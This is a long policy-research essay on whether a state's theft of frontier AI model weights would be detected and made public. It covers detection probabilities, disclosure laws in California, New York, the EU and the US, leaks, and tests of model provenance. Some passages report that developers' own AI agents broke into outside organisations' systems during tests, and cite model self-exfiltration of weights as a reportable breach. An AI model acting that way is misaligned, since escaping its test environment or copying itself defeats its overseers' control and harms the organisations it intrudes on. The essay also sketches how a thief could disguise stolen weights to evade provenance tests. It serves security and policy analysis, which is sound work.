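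Infobae's article argues that each AI laboratory is now effectively two companies: a tightly secured one that builds the model, and another that uses the same software as any other business to pay salaries and sell licences. The intruders came in through the second. The distinction is useful, but the incidents don't establish that the first is well defended. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the researchers made a sustained attempt to reach the weights, so their failure to get them is weak evidence about what a state could do.

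#### Why these cases are an imperfect guide

None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and in most of them the developer's own agents were acting on outside systems. The incidents are evidence about how well developers watch their systems and how openly they report what they find, but not that developers can resist a state. The list includes only incidents that came to light, so it can't show what share of incidents developers miss.

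The cases were in some ways easier to discover than a theft of weights. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because the intruders were in its own systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions. In a theft of weights, the developer is the victim, and other companies may have no reason to raise the alarm.

Other features make them harder to discover. Developers had placed their agents in test environments they believed were isolated, so they may have watched the agents less closely than the storage that holds their model weights. An agent misbehaving during a permitted test also looks more like normal work than an outsider copying the weights does.

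The delays still suggest that discovery is often slow. OpenAI didn't learn until August of a June event on the Medicare portal. Anthropic announced the April breaches at the end of July, and Gemini's breaches were confirmed about four months after they began. The quick discoveries involved intruders who were conspicuous or who intended to report what they had done.

### A range for detection

The chance that a developer already knows about a theft from the past four years depends on whether it would ever notice the intrusion, whether it has had enough time to notice, and whether it could then establish that the weights were copied. The estimate below assumes that the thief is a leading state and that the developer is at about SL2 or SL3.

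| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would eventually notice the intrusion | 40% | 80% |
| It has had enough time to notice | 74% | 88% |
| It can establish that someone copied the weights | 50% | 80% |
| **The developer knows of the theft** | **15%** | **56%** |

The time figures assume that states stole weights at a steady pace over the four years and that each undiscovered intruder faces a constant daily risk of discovery. If discovery takes 393 days on average, as with BRICKSTORM, 74% of the eventual discoveries would have happened by now. With a median of 122 days, the share would be 88%.

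The other two rows are judgements. Nobody knows how many espionage intrusions are never discovered, so the share that a developer would eventually notice could be below 40%. Even the CIA failed to notice the theft of its hacking tools. The high estimate assumes that the developer guards a few large files closely, keeps its logs for years and sometimes gets a warning from outside. The chance of establishing that the weights were taken depends mostly on those logs. Without them, a developer might know that a spy had reached the right part of its network but not what the spy took.

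A developer that strictly limits outgoing data, and applies the same rules to every partner that holds a copy, might have a better than 56% chance of noticing a theft. One that loses its weights through a trusted employee or an unmonitored partner might have much less than a 15% chance. The lower half of the 15% to 56% range matters more for interpreting the clean record, because that interpretation depends mainly on whether thefts from weakly defended developers become known.

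Even at the top of the range, *d*, the chance that a theft is public by now, would be about 0.61 if developers published every theft they knew of and the thief's side independently exposed another 10%. The *d* of 0.9 in the more optimistic worked case would therefore require much better detection than developers have shown so far, unless a rival's products revealed many of the thefts.

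## If the developer or its government knew, would the public be told?

A private American developer that discovered a state had copied its weights could usually keep the theft from the public without breaking the law. Some rules would require it to inform a government office, but those offices do not have to publish what they learn. Only listed companies must publicly announce a theft, and only when it matters to their investors. Otherwise, the public would learn of the theft only if the developer or a government chose to announce it or somebody leaked it.

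### What OpenAI did in 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting. Its report, which relied on two anonymous sources, also appeared in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

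According to these two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not see the breach as a threat to national security.

A developer that had lost only its weights could also say that no customer data was missing. It could not dismiss the threat to national security if it knew that a state was responsible, but a company often can't tell who an intruder works for. OpenAI did not inform the FBI, which could have checked the company's belief about the hacker.

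OpenAI may act differently now. In 2026, it and Anthropic announced several incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Those announcements are only modest evidence that they would disclose a theft of weights, because the affected organisations could have revealed the incidents first, whereas the developer might be the only victim of a theft of weights.

Both companies also published detailed accounts of Chinese distillation campaigns, accusing other companies of abusing a service that was open to customers. Announcing a theft of weights would instead mean admitting that their own defences had failed.

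### What F5 did in 2025

A state stole valuable files from F5, a listed American company that sells networking and security products, and F5 told the public. F5 reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, that it had learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. The intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP, its main product, and took parts of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still repairing.

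On 12 September, the US Department of Justice decided that a delay in public disclosure was warranted. F5 published its notice on 15 October, 67 days after it learned of the intrusion. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributes the delay to "ongoing law enforcement considerations".

In its notice, F5 blamed a state but did not name it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the intrusion has since been linked to UNC5221, the suspected Chinese group behind the BRICKSTORM campaign, and that the group had been inside F5's network for more than a year. The public therefore learned of the intrusion at least 14 months after it began.

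The government also had a reason to end the secrecy, because F5's customers needed to protect themselves. CISA ordered federal agencies to find their BIG-IP devices and update the core products by 22 October. Stolen weights create no comparable emergency for an AI developer's customers, who can't recover the copy by installing an update. The government would therefore have less need to warn the public, and might prefer to keep watching the thief.

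F5 also faced a lawsuit after it disclosed its cybersecurity incident. Hagens Berman's *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Faces Securities Class Action Amid Cybersecurity Incident* (2025), a law firm's press release, describes a suit on behalf of people who bought F5 shares in the year before and just after the announcement. The release also raises questions about the timing of F5's disclosure, so a listed company can face legal trouble for disclosing an incident too late as well as for having bad news to announce.

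F5 had a legal duty to tell its investors, whereas OpenAI decided it didn't need to tell anyone outside the company. These cases are a reason to look closely at what the law requires, though two are too few to show how developers in general would behave.

### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

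The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Theft alone does not qualify, however valuable the model, because the model itself has to play a part in the harm. It could do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

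A theft could become reportable later if the thief used the model to injure someone, but the developer would know to report it only if it discovered that its model had contributed to the injury. If a state used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, investigators might identify the flaw and even the hackers without learning which model the hackers had used.

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists changes lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents. One of them limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting harmless incidents, but it also leaves out espionage, whose harm may appear only years later or stay secret.

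The public might never learn of a theft, even one that the developer had to report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A theft by a state could easily fall under one of those exceptions.

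SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under this rule, a developer that knew of a theft could stay silent, but it might break the law by telling the public that its dangerous models had never left its control. A specific denial is therefore better evidence than silence that no theft occurred.

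### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot have revealed any theft yet. The amendment that rewrote it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition as California, under which a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York's deadline is shorter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York also exempts the reports from public disclosure, and the office's first yearly summary is not due until 2028.

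The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have covered more thefts. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it applied to any theft of a model's weights that was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Theft by a hostile state of a model that could help to design weapons might well have met that standard.

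The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating the changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended law lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask developers for more information about thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, though the office does not have to.

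### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The relevant article, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the qualifying harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A lawyer could argue that losing exclusive control of a model is serious harm to property. But the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, which doesn't naturally describe someone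 copying the system's files.

The EU also has a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and its wording on theft is much clearer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The "self-" in brackets means that the term covers both a model copying itself out and a person copying it, and either counts even if nobody is injured.

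A company that has signed the code must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, unless the circumstances are exceptional. It must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that the model's involvement led to the breach. Until the case is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

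These rules would make it harder for a developer to hide a theft from every government, but they don't require the developer or the AI Office to tell the public. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

A company could argue that the code does not apply because its model was the target of a theft and did not "lead to" the breach, although that reading would make little sense of the code's reference to exfiltration. The code covers a model's entire lifecycle, but the Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that a company uses only internally.

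If US officials had asked an American company to keep a theft secret, it might also have to choose between honoring that request and telling the AI Office within five days. The code allows a company to redact its regular reports on its models where its country's national security laws require it, but the section on incident reports mentions only redactions required by EU law.

### American federal rules

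F5 followed Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. A company subject to the rule must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company therefore can't wait until it has lost money, and F5 filed its notice even though it had seen no material effect on its operations.

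The Attorney General can postpone the notice if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days. It can be extended by up to 30 days, and then by up to 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. To wait beyond 120 days, the company needs separate permission from the SEC.

Even a listed developer might not have to disclose a theft, because the theft might not be material to its investors. BIG-IP brings in more revenue than any other F5 product, so F5's investors had an obvious interest in the stolen code. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and the nearly $200 million reported for training Gemini Ultra is less than 0.1% of that. Alphabet might reasonably conclude that investors would not care about the theft of a single model that it would soon replace. They probably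 would care if the theft wiped out Google's lead over its competitors or made customers doubt the security of its cloud services.

OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held for nearly all the years in which a state could have stolen their weights, so Item 1.05 could not have forced them to announce most thefts they might have discovered. A stock-market listing would bring a developer under the rule for later incidents. A listed cloud provider might also have to file a notice if a thief took a private developer's weights from its servers, but only if the incident was material to the provider's own investors.

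Another federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, so the law could not have exposed thefts that developers discovered before that deadline. The proposed rule would probably cover a large AI developer and a theft of its weights. But CIRCIA shields the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so they would inform officials and not the public.

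### One theft under every rule

Suppose a state copies the weights of an unreleased model from an American developer. The developer notices and can prove what happened. The state uses the model only for its own research, so nobody is hurt, and it takes no customer data. The table gives the most likely reading of each rule.

| Rule | Would the developer have to report the theft? | Who would receive the report? | Would the rule make the theft public? |
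|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt | Nobody | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, because nobody was hurt | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act without the code | Probably not | Nobody | No |
| EU code, if the developer has signed it | Probably, within five days | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | No |
| SEC rule, listed developer | Only if the theft is material | Investors and the public, within four business days of that decision | Yes, possibly after a delay |
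| SEC rule, private developer | No | Nobody | No |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | Probably, within 72 hours | CISA | No |

A private developer that had signed the EU code might therefore have to tell officials in Brussels but have no clear duty to tell anyone in California, even if it were based there. None of the AI laws in the table would yet have applied to a theft in 2023 or 2024.

Governments may still learn of more thefts than the table suggests. A developer that believes a foreign intelligence service is in its network has good reason to ask the FBI or NSA for help. But what it shares with them voluntarily doesn't become public either.

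### Employees and journalists

OpenAI's 2023 breach became public because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Journalists were also the first to reveal the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic in 2026. The public can therefore learn about a breach from the press even when the company has no legal duty to disclose it.

Employees who want to report a theft have narrow legal protection. The California Assembly committee's analysis explains that SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, although contractors may run the systems a thief breaches.

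The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's disclosure requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer would have no duty to report a theft that hurt nobody, so staying silent about one would not by itself violate those requirements.

The danger test may be more useful. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer stores its models as well as how it uses them. An employee could argue that a developer creates such a risk when it stores a model that could help build biological weapons and doesn't secure it adequately, and that a theft proves the security was inadequate.

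Such a report would go to officials, and California exempts it from public records requests. The attorney general's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates, but the public learns nothing from that process.

Going outside these channels can be risky. After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Fortune (2024) linked the memo to the breach. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him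 over the concerns he raised. Whoever is right, other employees could conclude that speaking up might endanger their jobs.

As on the thief's side, a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose that 400 OpenAI employees heard about the breach in April 2023 and that the first effective leak came 15 months later. That is one leak in 500 person-years, or a 0.2% chance per person per year. At this rate, a secret known to 30 people would have an 11% chance of becoming public within two years, compared with 70% for one known to 300.

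The estimate is based on a single case, known only because it leaked, and an assumed number of employees. Including breaches that companies successfully hid would lower the rate. A state's theft of a frontier model would be a much bigger story than a hacked discussion forum, which could make people more willing to talk. But a developer that expected this could tell far fewer employees than OpenAI did.

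### Questions from Congress

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies about Chinese espionage and asked what they would do after a theft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the standard letter, which asked for written answers by 26 May.

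The senators asked whether each company believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to them. They also asked for its policy on notifying the US government if it detected or suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied the weights. Any company without such a policy was asked to say so and explain why. The senators would have had less need to ask about notification if companies already had a general legal duty to notify the government.

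The letter didn't ask whether anyone had stolen the company's weights, so the company could answer every question truthfully without mentioning a past theft. It could also decline to answer, because a letter from individual senators is not a subpoena.

Congress has stronger powers, since a committee can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents, and false statements to Congress can be crimes. A direct question at a public hearing would pressure an executive who knew of a theft. But the executive could ask to answer in private, especially if officials had classified the details, and members would then know more than the public.

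### Why a government might keep the secret

An American intelligence agency that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its source, as with Venona. It might also warn the developer but prevent it from speaking openly, by briefing only a few employees with security clearances, who could be prosecuted for disclosing classified information from the briefing. The developer's own discoveries aren't automatically classified, but it might struggle to discuss them without revealing what the agency had told it.

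A government may also want to study the thief. If the thief doesn't know it has been detected, investigators can watch which systems it enters and who receives the files. They might also leave altered files for it to steal. Publicity would end the operation. It might also upset diplomatic talks, or embarrass a government that had encouraged companies to build valuable models faster than they could protect them.

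Going public would also have benefits, since it would warn other developers and could support sanctions, criminal charges or tighter controls on chip exports. The September 2026 joint advisory on distillation shows that American agencies are willing to accuse Chinese AI companies by name. But distillation was already well known, and the agencies could describe it with little risk of exposing a secret source.

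A government can keep a theft secret for decades. US rules generally require automatic declassification after 25 years, with exceptions for some secrets, such as information that would expose human sources. Records of a theft in 2024 could therefore stay classified until 2049 or later. Officials can also publish only part of a report. A joint House report of November 2026, for instance, has a classified annex.

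The public heard about the F5 theft 33 days after the Justice Department decided to postpone a notice that F5 had a legal duty to publish. This is evidence that governments don't always hide thefts for years. But a private AI developer has no legal duty to publish such a notice, so the government would not need a formal delay, and no 30-day limit would apply. If the developer and the government both preferred silence, they could keep the theft secret indefinitely.

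### A range for disclosure

The estimates below are of the chance that the public already knows about a theft the developer has confirmed. Each row after the first assumes that the routes in earlier rows have not revealed the theft.

| How the public learns | Private developer, low | Private developer, high | Listed developer, low | Listed developer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer announces it | 10% | 35% | 30% | 70% |
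| An employee or journalist reveals it | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| A government reveals it | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| **The public knows** | **23%** | **67%** | **40%** | **85%** |

Under the low estimate for a private developer, the theft has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 77% chance of staying secret and a 23% chance of becoming public.

The figures for an announcement are judgements. The low figure for a private developer reflects OpenAI's silence in 2023 and the lack of any duty to disclose a theft. The high figure allows for the greater openness of 2026, and for a developer that expects the news to leak and wants to give its own account first. A listed developer is more likely to announce a theft because the SEC rule requires it to disclose material incidents, but it might decide that the theft isn't material.

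The range for leaks comes from the 0.2% rate, which gives a 10% chance of a leak over two years if about 26 people know of the theft, and a 40% chance if about 130 do. The figures for government disclosure are low because officials would often have a source or an investigation to protect.

These ranges apply to a public report that a state stole the weights. A vaguer notice would be more likely. A developer could say that some of its systems were compromised, as NXP did in its annual report for 2019, without revealing that weights were stolen.

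Developers with weak defences may also be the least likely to disclose a theft, though their disclosures would be the most informative. They have more to be embarrassed about and may be unable to prove exactly what the thief took. A careful developer that lost its weights to an extraordinary operation could say that few companies could have stopped the attack.

To interpret the absence of publicly known thefts, we have to combine this range with the 15% to 56% chance that the developer knows of the theft. The chance that a state's theft would be both known to the developer and public by now is then 3% to 37% for a private developer and 6% to 47% for a listed one. Exposure by the thief's side would add a few percentage points to each figure.

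## Would a rival's sudden progress give a theft away?

A rival's progress would probably reveal a theft only if the thief released or sold something close to the stolen model. Faster progress alone would be weak evidence of theft, because a company can also catch up through distillation, hiring, published research and better chips.

### What each use would leave behind

A state that had copied a closed model's weights could use them in at least five ways.

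| Use | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|
| Run the model in secret | Almost nothing |
| Adapt it for intelligence work | Perhaps malware or phishing emails that it helped to write |
| Study its design | Perhaps a similar design in a later model |
| Train a new model on its outputs | The new model, if outsiders can use it |
| Publish the model or sell access to it | Its answers, and its weights if the thief publishes them |

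If an intelligence service ran or adapted the stolen model on its own servers, outsiders would see only the results of its operations, which rarely reveal the model used.

Studying the stolen model's design would be almost as hard to detect. If a rival later adopted a similar architecture, it might have learned the idea from a former employee or worked it out independently. The original developer would have something to test if the rival trained a new model on the stolen one's outputs or put a copy on public sale.

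### How Sinovel's turbines exposed a theft

American Superconductor, a US company that supplied control systems to the Chinese wind turbine manufacturer Sinovel, discovered that Sinovel had stolen its software because Sinovel used the software in its products. In March 2011, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary secretly copied source code for Sinovel. That June, American Superconductor's staff examined a Sinovel turbine in China and found a version of the software that their company had not supplied.

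The engineer's messages to Sinovel helped prove the theft. Sinovel also put software compiled from the stolen code into turbines in Massachusetts, where American investigators could reach them. In January 2018, a US jury convicted the company of stealing trade secrets.

American Superconductor found the theft within about three months because it had access to its customer's turbines and knew what software should be in them. An AI developer has no such access to a foreign intelligence service's servers. It could inspect the stolen model only if the thief offered it to outsiders, and even then it might see only the model's answers.

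### Testing whether two models share an origin

Researchers have developed several ways to test whether one model derives from another. The tests require different kinds of access, and each can raise false alarms.

| What the tester compares | What the tester needs | What further training does | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both sets of weights | Changes the numbers but often leaves a detectable match | A crude measure that unrelated models also satisfy |
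| Tokenizer and architecture | Both designs | Usually leaves them unchanged, though a thief can alter them | Developers reusing published designs |
| Patterns in outputs | The ability to query both models | Can weaken or change the patterns | Distillation and shared training data |

#### Comparing weights

Comparing the weights directly gives the strongest evidence of theft. Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that train separately should not end up with closely matching internal units. But a thief can reorder those units and adjust the connections between them so that the model behaves as before but no longer matches the original in a simple number-by-number comparison.

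*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) bases a test on this reordering. If two models were trained independently, the order of one model's units should be unrelated to the order of the other's. The tester measures how similar the models are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again. With 99 shuffles, two independent models have a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar in their original order than in every shuffled version.

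The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. The exact probability holds only under assumptions about the models' architecture and training. The researchers propose a different test for cases where a thief might have deliberately disguised a model, which compares how the models' internal units respond to the same text. This test worked well in experiments but has no exact guarantee against false alarms.

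Both tests need both sets of weights. If a thief published a disguised copy of a closed model, the original developer could run the tests, but independent researchers could not unless the developer gave them access to the original weights. Outsiders might therefore have to take the developer's word for the result.

#### Comparing tokenizers and architecture

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. Two companies are unlikely to choose tens of thousands of identical fragments by chance, so a match between their vocabularies suggests copying. But the match does not show that anyone copied the weights, because many developers publish their tokenizers and others legally reuse them.

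Architecture is even weaker evidence. Many models have the same number of layers or arrange their components in the same way because their developers read the same papers. And a mismatch doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who wanted to hide a model's origin could replace its tokenizer or add layers, then train it further to recover any lost performance.

#### Comparing outputs

If a rival only sells access to its model, the original developer can examine only the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the suspect model many random prompts and counts how often its next token matches the alleged parent's. It also compares the suspect with unrelated control models, because even unrelated models often agree. For example, most will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The test finds a common origin only if the suspect agrees with the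 alleged parent significantly more often than with the control it matches most.

In two collections with more than 600 models in total, about 90–95% of the models that the test flagged were derived from the alleged parent, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. The largest model in the collections had about 4 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 700 times as many. The test's accuracy could be different for models of that size or for a thief trying to avoid detection.

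A test can also produce mostly false alarms when theft is rare. Suppose a developer tests 200 models, one of which is a stolen copy. If the test flags 85% of stolen copies and 1% of independent models, it will flag on average 0.85 stolen copies and about two independent models. Only about 30% of its alarms would be correct, so the developer would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

Further training makes the comparison harder. *Stemma* (2026) notes that tests based on particular answers can become unreliable when the prompt, the deployment or the model itself changes. It instead sorts answers into a limited set of choices, so that changes in wording matter less. In its experiments, this separated related models from unrelated ones better than existing methods did.

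A developer can also give its model a fingerprint in advance, such as the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires that a fingerprint survive changes to the model and not appear in independently trained models. The developer must still be able to query the stolen copy, so a fingerprint doesn't help against a state that keeps the model to itself.

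Outsiders have uncovered the undisclosed origin of at least one AI model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the House investigators' finding that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. But Moonshot's model was open-weight and Composer 2 was on sale, so outsiders had far more evidence to examine than they would after a secret theft of a closed model.

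#### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Even when both sets of weights are public, people can disagree about whether one model came from the other. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the dispute was about credit and licensing, not theft.

HonestAGI measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer, which gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last. The two profiles had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research unit, denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model.

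Huawei's defenders replied that the same method also found high correlations between models with no known common origin. This is a serious objection because two profiles of a few dozen values each can look similar even when the models are unrelated. For example, if the variation rises steadily from the first layer to the last in both models, the correlation will be high even if two companies trained them separately. We can't conclude much from the figure of 0.927 unless we know how often unrelated models score as high.

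An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that the team had copied other companies' models, but nobody publicly confirmed the author's identity. The dispute was never resolved. A developer accusing a rival of stealing closed weights could face the same difficulty, and outsiders would also be unable to check its comparison.

### A new model trained on the stolen one

Instead of selling a copy of the stolen model, a thief could use it to train a new one. The new model would have its own weights, so comparing them directly with the original's would probably reveal no match. Its answers might still resemble the original's, but they would also do so after ordinary distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

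Having the weights would make this training more effective. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that distillation today often means using a model to create training data. The method that Google researchers introduced in 2015 instead trains a new model on the probabilities that the old one assigns to each possible answer. Customers of a closed model usually see only its answer, but a thief with the weights could see the probability of every possible next token and learn more from each example.

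The distillation campaigns against American companies therefore make a theft easier to hide. If a Chinese model resembles Claude, the obvious explanation is that its developer trained it on Claude's answers, as Anthropic says several companies have done. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has gained abilities this way, others can distil from its models. The benefits of a single theft could spread through the Chinese industry in the same way, and the other companies might not know about it.

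A developer could compare its customer logs with the rival's model. If the rival's model reproduced unusual features of a model that nobody outside the company had used, distillation through customer accounts could not explain them. This would be much better evidence of theft than a similar writing style, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The rival might have obtained that model's outputs from an employee or contractor, or through unauthorised access of the kind that outsiders gained to Mythos Preview.

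### How large a jump would stand out

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese developer that normally trails by four months would not surprise anyone just by matching a four-month-old American model.

Other estimates differ by several months. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Mahmood put China about seven months behind in April 2026. A House committee claimed in 2025 that the American lead was closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. These figures do not all measure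 the same thing, but they show that it is hard to tell whether a gain of two or three months is real.

Suppose the usual lag is four months and individual releases vary around it, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Only about 2% of releases made without theft would then match the frontier within one month. A rival would therefore need to cut the lag by three months before its model looked unusual.

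Even that would be weak evidence if many companies were releasing models. With 20 independent releases a year, there is a 37% chance that at least one honest release would come that close. A rival that matched a new model two weeks before that model's release would be much more suspicious. In the same example, an honest release has about a 0.1% chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of 20 would in a year is about 3%. The standard deviation is an assumption, however, and benchmarks can mislead because a model may do well on tests its developer prepared it for.

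A thief could also avoid a visible jump by delaying the release of its model or making the public version slightly worse. If it used a stolen model to speed up its own research, as Banerjee suggests, the gap might narrow gradually. The AI Security Institute's estimates show the gap narrowing in this way, but distillation and other legal or illegal ways of catching up could have caused that without any theft of weights.

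### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced its first such model only four months earlier. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, R1's release was the first time a Chinese developer had seemingly innovated ahead of most American companies.

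DeepSeek was then accused of distillation. Its model often called itself ChatGPT, and reports suggested that OpenAI had found evidence of improper use of its models. The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in their September 2026 advisory.

DeepSeek's low costs also raised suspicion. The company reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1, but that figure covered only the computing for the official training run, about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, and not earlier experiments or the research behind the design. Help Net Security reports that the American agencies also object that it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The gap between DeepSeek's costs and those of American developers was therefore smaller than the $5.6 million figure suggested.

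DeepSeek had other ways to make fast progress. It trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, and it employed many researchers who had trained in China. It also published its method for R1, which included rewarding the model for solving problems with checkable answers. Other researchers then reproduced parts of the method on smaller models, so the approach worked without secret weights.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so OpenAI could compare them with its own models' weights. OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation but not of stealing weights. This is good evidence that R1 was not a lightly altered copy of an OpenAI model, because OpenAI had little reason to stay silent about a copy that anyone could download. It is much weaker evidence that no state had OpenAI's weights, since a state that had them might not have shared them with DeepSeek.

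### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

Kratsios did not publish evidence for the claim about Fable. According to The Insider's Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included answers from Claude, but it does not show which version they came from, or whether Moonshot gathered them deliberately or found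 them online.

Moonshot denied the accusation. According to HaystackID, a legal-services company, Moonshot employee Randy Xian argued that K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable became available, too soon to have copied it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

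The short interval would support a theft of weights only if someone had shown that K3 contained material from Fable in particular. In that case, a thief might have had Fable before its release. But Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models for months, and Anthropic had counted more than 3.4 million exchanges with the company by February. Those exchanges could explain why K3 called itself Claude, even if Moonshot never had access to Fable.

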